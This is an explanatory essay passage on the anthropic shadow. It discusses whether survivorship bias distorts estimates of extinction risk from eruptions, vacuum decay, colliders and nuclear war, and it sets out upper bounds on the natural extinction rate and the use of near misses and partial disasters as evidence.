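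To illustrate the model used by Ćirković and colleagues, suppose each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a giant eruption during some period, and each eruption has a 10% chance of sparing the inhabitants. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and the inhabitants of 50 of the other 500 survive theirs. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. If only 1% of eruptions spared the inhabitants, the true chance would be about 50 times the rate among the survivors. For a disaster that always kills everyone, the researchers conclude that people should place no confidence in historical estimates.

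The idea has spread well beyond volcanoes. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses it to answer people who point out that the world has never ended when somebody said it would. The post argues that only survivors can notice that a prophet of doom was wrong, and so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". If that is right, the factor of 926 is worthless.

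### Thomas's case against it

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow has essentially no effect on how people should estimate risks. Thomas's reason is that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it makes no difference by itself that they could not easily have had other evidence.

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from comparisons with ordinary survivorship bias, which Thomas thinks are misleading. Suppose David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were bad for them. But if he picks ten young people on the diet at random and all ten live to 100, he has good evidence that the diet is healthy. In both cases, David's centenarians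 could not have died of a heart attack at 60. The cases differ in how the people entered his sample, so we need to know which case our own survival resembles.

To answer it, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth with eruptions like those above and knows how often they are fatal. Jack belongs to a late generation and wants to estimate the chance of an eruption from the geological record. Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where everyone is safe. She could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, but Jack could not have. Still, they know the same geology, and each knows that both of them exist. Jill should clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Thomas sees nothing in the fact "I am Jack" that gives Jack a reason to disagree with her.

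The figure of 5.5 is wrong because it comes from calculating how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. But Jack knows how many eruptions there were and wants to find the rate. To see why the answers differ, suppose he finds one eruption in eleven generations, eruptions kill everyone 90% of the time, and the true rate is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2.

His species had a 39% chance of lasting eleven generations at the lower rate and only a 0.14% chance at the higher rate. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 281. Once Jack takes survival for granted, however, a history with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times likelier at the higher rate, because survivors tend to have had few eruptions. Putting the two together, the evidence favours the lower rate by

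281 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 72.

Jack would also have got 72 if he had ignored survival and counted one eruption in eleven generations, as he might count heads in coin tosses. According to Thomas, people who believe in the shadow notice the 3.9 and forget the 281. He compares this to interpreting a patient's medical test without considering how common the disease is.

Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using the example of a planet where a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. They still have no reason to correct their estimate, because a blue sky is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. This reasoning is uncontroversial when only the colour of the sky is at stake, so anyone who defends the anthropic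 shadow has to explain why it would fail when the catastrophe kills people.

### Does your own existence count as evidence?

Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to argue against the view that you can't learn anything from the fact that you exist because you should never be surprised to exist. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and live. If you learn nothing from surviving, you should be willing to switch guns for the second round. But people who always switch have to use the dangerous gun once, and only about 1 in 1,000 of them will survive both rounds. About half of those who keep the same gun will survive. Keeping the same gun makes you about 500 times more likely to live, so it would be odd to insist that you learned nothing from surviving the first round.

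The dispute also arises outside the study of risk. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper about quantum mechanics, accepts that we should not expect to observe a lifeless world, but argues that this does not explain why there is any life. It acknowledges that its main argument fails if we should take existence for granted from the start. Whether we should do so also determines whether the factor of 281 in Jack's case belongs in the calculation.

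Philosophers have two rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world. The first, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. The second, the self-indication assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who might have existed, which makes worlds with many people more probable. The two rules lead to very different conclusions about the doomsday argument. Suppose there will be either a billion humans or a trillion, with equal probability, and you find that you are among the first billion. The odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of a billion under the self-sampling assumption, because you would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that early if there were a trillion. The odds stay even under the self-indication assumption, because the larger population starts with a 1,000 to 1 advantage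 that exactly cancels this effect.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions agree about the anthropic shadow in a simple model of the Cold War from Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. In half of all possible worlds, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction, and in the other half it has a 10% chance. Self-sampling starts with a 50% chance of being in a dangerous world, and self-indication starts with 43.6%. But for somebody living after a cold war, both give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low, which leaves a 1.1% chance that they live in a dangerous world.

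Crisford found that the shadow can still arise if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and the reference class is narrow. The reference class is the group of observers from whom you imagine yourself to be a random draw. With enough planets, somebody will survive to any given date however dangerous the universe is. If you think of yourself as a random draw from only the people alive at that date, being alive then is no evidence of how dangerous the universe is. In Jack's case the 281 disappears, and he is left with the 3.9 in favour of frequent eruptions.

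But there seems to be no good reason to restrict the reference class to people alive at a single date. If the class includes people who lived earlier, then frequent eruptions would put most people in the early generations, and finding yourself in a late one is again evidence of safety. It is also unclear whether our date would be 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, 100,000 years after people began to speak, or something else. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a method for reasoning about life elsewhere in the universe, and find that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference provided the class is large enough. A class restricted to a single date is very small, so this finding may not apply to it.

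A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropically Blind* describes a case where the anthropic shadow would be real. Somebody summons a hero to a world that has already survived 1,079 attacks. If the summoning works only for worlds that are still fighting, that record is poor evidence that the attacks are easy to repel, since other worlds may have fallen. The hero is like one of David's hand-picked centenarians because something outside the world searched for a survivor, whereas we have no reason to think that anybody searched for us.

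Thomas's argument also assumes a particular way of applying known chances. If you know that a coin is fair, you should normally be 50% confident that it will land heads. Thomas applies this rule to people who already know who they are, but someone could instead apply it to an imaginary earlier state in which they did not know which person in the world they were. The two versions conflict when the toss affects how many people will ever live, because finding out who you are then counts in favour of worlds with few people. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange imaginary state, but he expects this to be controversial. A reader who takes the other view and also accepts the self-sampling assumption will be more worried about extinction, but because of the doomsday argument rather than disasters missing from the geological record.

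Some people still argue that the shadow is real. In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), Turchin argues that in most plausible cases it should cut our estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. He thinks a greater danger is that some catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, we have no more reason to think a catastrophe is overdue than the ordinary geological evidence gives us. Thomas's case seems stronger. The shadow usually wouldn't apply to a lost civilisation anyway, because our relation to it would be like Jill's to the Earth.

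### How rare natural extinctions must be

Researchers have tried to set limits on natural risks that don't depend on whether the anthropic shadow is real. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked at disasters that could sterilise a planet or destroy a whole region of space. They began with objects whose destruction would not have killed us. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years, since we can still detect each one's pull on the others.

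That check cannot work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached their part of space. Earth formed fairly late, so the disasters are probably rare. They calculated that the average time between disasters is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

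Tegmark and Bostrom then applied their limit of one natural disaster per billion years to colliders. If nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as RHIC does, the collider's risk is below one in a trillion per year. According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), RHIC had been running for five years on a flawed safety report when they noticed and fixed the problem with observers.

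Kent disagrees in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, because an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If a planet's chance of survival each year is the same whenever it formed, its formation date is no evidence of how common asteroids are. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space before any planets formed there. Kent also notes that, on cautious assumptions, nature's advantage over the collider falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. He also disputes that a one-in-a-trillion risk is reassuring when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

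Thomas thinks the argument from planet formation was unnecessary. The universe has lasted 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay reaching us, and taking that at face value gives a 95% lower limit of about 4.5 billion years, which is more reassuring than the 2.5 billion from planet formation. If he is right, the collider report did not have the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom tried to close.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how likely humans are to go extinct from natural causes. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so any rate that makes surviving that long very unlikely is probably wrong. Their looser limit excludes rates that give less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, and their tighter limit excludes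 rates that give less than a one-in-ten chance. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the 81 years since people built the first nuclear weapons.

| Record of survival | Length | Annual risk almost certainly below | Annual risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, cautious date | 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
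| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| Humans with nuclear weapons | 81 years | 1 in 6 | 1 in 35 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined whether survivorship bias could undermine this evidence. If science takes a long time to develop, any species able to study its own past will find a long one. They modelled this in several ways and found that it usually makes little difference. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would be those that had done so unusually fast, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history. A history of 200,000 years would still be evidence of safety. When science depends on a single lucky step, the bias weakens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

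The bias becomes serious only if science takes a nearly fixed length of time to develop, say 195,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving early. Some researchers consider this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas argues that even the fixed-time case creates no bias, because if science does take 195,000 years, humans' survival for long enough to develop it is itself evidence that extinction is rare.

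Other evidence supports the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and one estimate of the typical lifespan of a human-like species is about 970,000 years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

### Why the limits don't cover new technology

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined while our ancestors were alive. Asteroids threatened people 150,000 years ago much as they do now, so each year since counts as a trial. Nobody had nuclear weapons then, and surviving without them is not evidence about the risk of having them. The record for nuclear weapons is 81 years long, and the table shows how little that proves. It is compatible with an annual risk of 1 in 50, which would make humanity unlikely to last another century. A technology that is a year old has almost no record.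 Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and other disasters that become possible only once somebody invents the means.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly compare the natural risk of extinction with the risk from nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their upper bound on the natural rate. Both figures are guesses, but they would have to be far too high for the natural risk to have been greater.

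Some risks are partly natural, such as a disease that evolves without human help and then spreads by aeroplane. The limits are of some use here, because they show how much modern conditions would have to have raised the risk. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction has to explain how modern conditions made them at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

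### Near misses and partial disasters

A living species has no examples of its own extinction, but it can count its near misses. Near misses also leave observers behind, so even people who believe in the anthropic shadow can use them as evidence.

Suppose, for example, that a serious false alarm of nuclear attack occurs once every five years, and that two checks stand between an alarm and an accidental launch. If each check fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, one alarm in 100 will end in a launch, or about one launch every 500 years. If whatever defeats one check always defeats the other as well, one alarm in ten will end in a launch, or about one every 50 years. The probability of going 81 years without an accidental launch is about 85% at the lower rate and about 20% at the higher rate, so the record of survival alone favours the lower rate by only about four to one.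 An investigator could learn much more from detailed accounts of the false alarms, which could show how often each check failed and whether the failures had a common cause.

These figures are invented, and real incidents are harder to interpret. Bostrom cites a 2013 study that used a set of near misses to estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that scholars such as Mueller and Kenneth Waltz think nuclear war was always very unlikely. Both sides are looking at much the same incidents, but they disagree about how close any of them came to war.

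Partial disasters provide another way to estimate the risk of extinction, but an unreliable one. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2%. If the rate fell tenfold again for events that kill everyone, it would be 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 per year. But 0.2% per year over five centuries amounts to about one event, which is very little evidence for a trend. The extrapolated rate is also nearly three times the highest natural rate consistent with 200,000 years of human survival. Killing the last isolated groups of people is probably much harder than killing the first tenth of the population, at least for the kinds of disaster in the historical record.

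The lack of partial disasters can be informative too. If our ancestors had survived a dangerous planet only through extreme luck, we should expect to find signs of several narrow escapes. Some researchers think the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped humans out. But people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. Taylor reports a similar argument from Michael Vassar about nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild and have descendants. If such wars were very likely, most people would be born after one, and we would expect to find evidence of one in our past.

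This reasoning works only for dangers that come in different sizes. People who have lived through many small eruptions, wars or epidemics can learn something about large ones. The fire that Teller feared in 1942 would either have gone out at once or burned the whole atmosphere, so no number of safe explosions with smaller bombs could have included a partial version of it to count.
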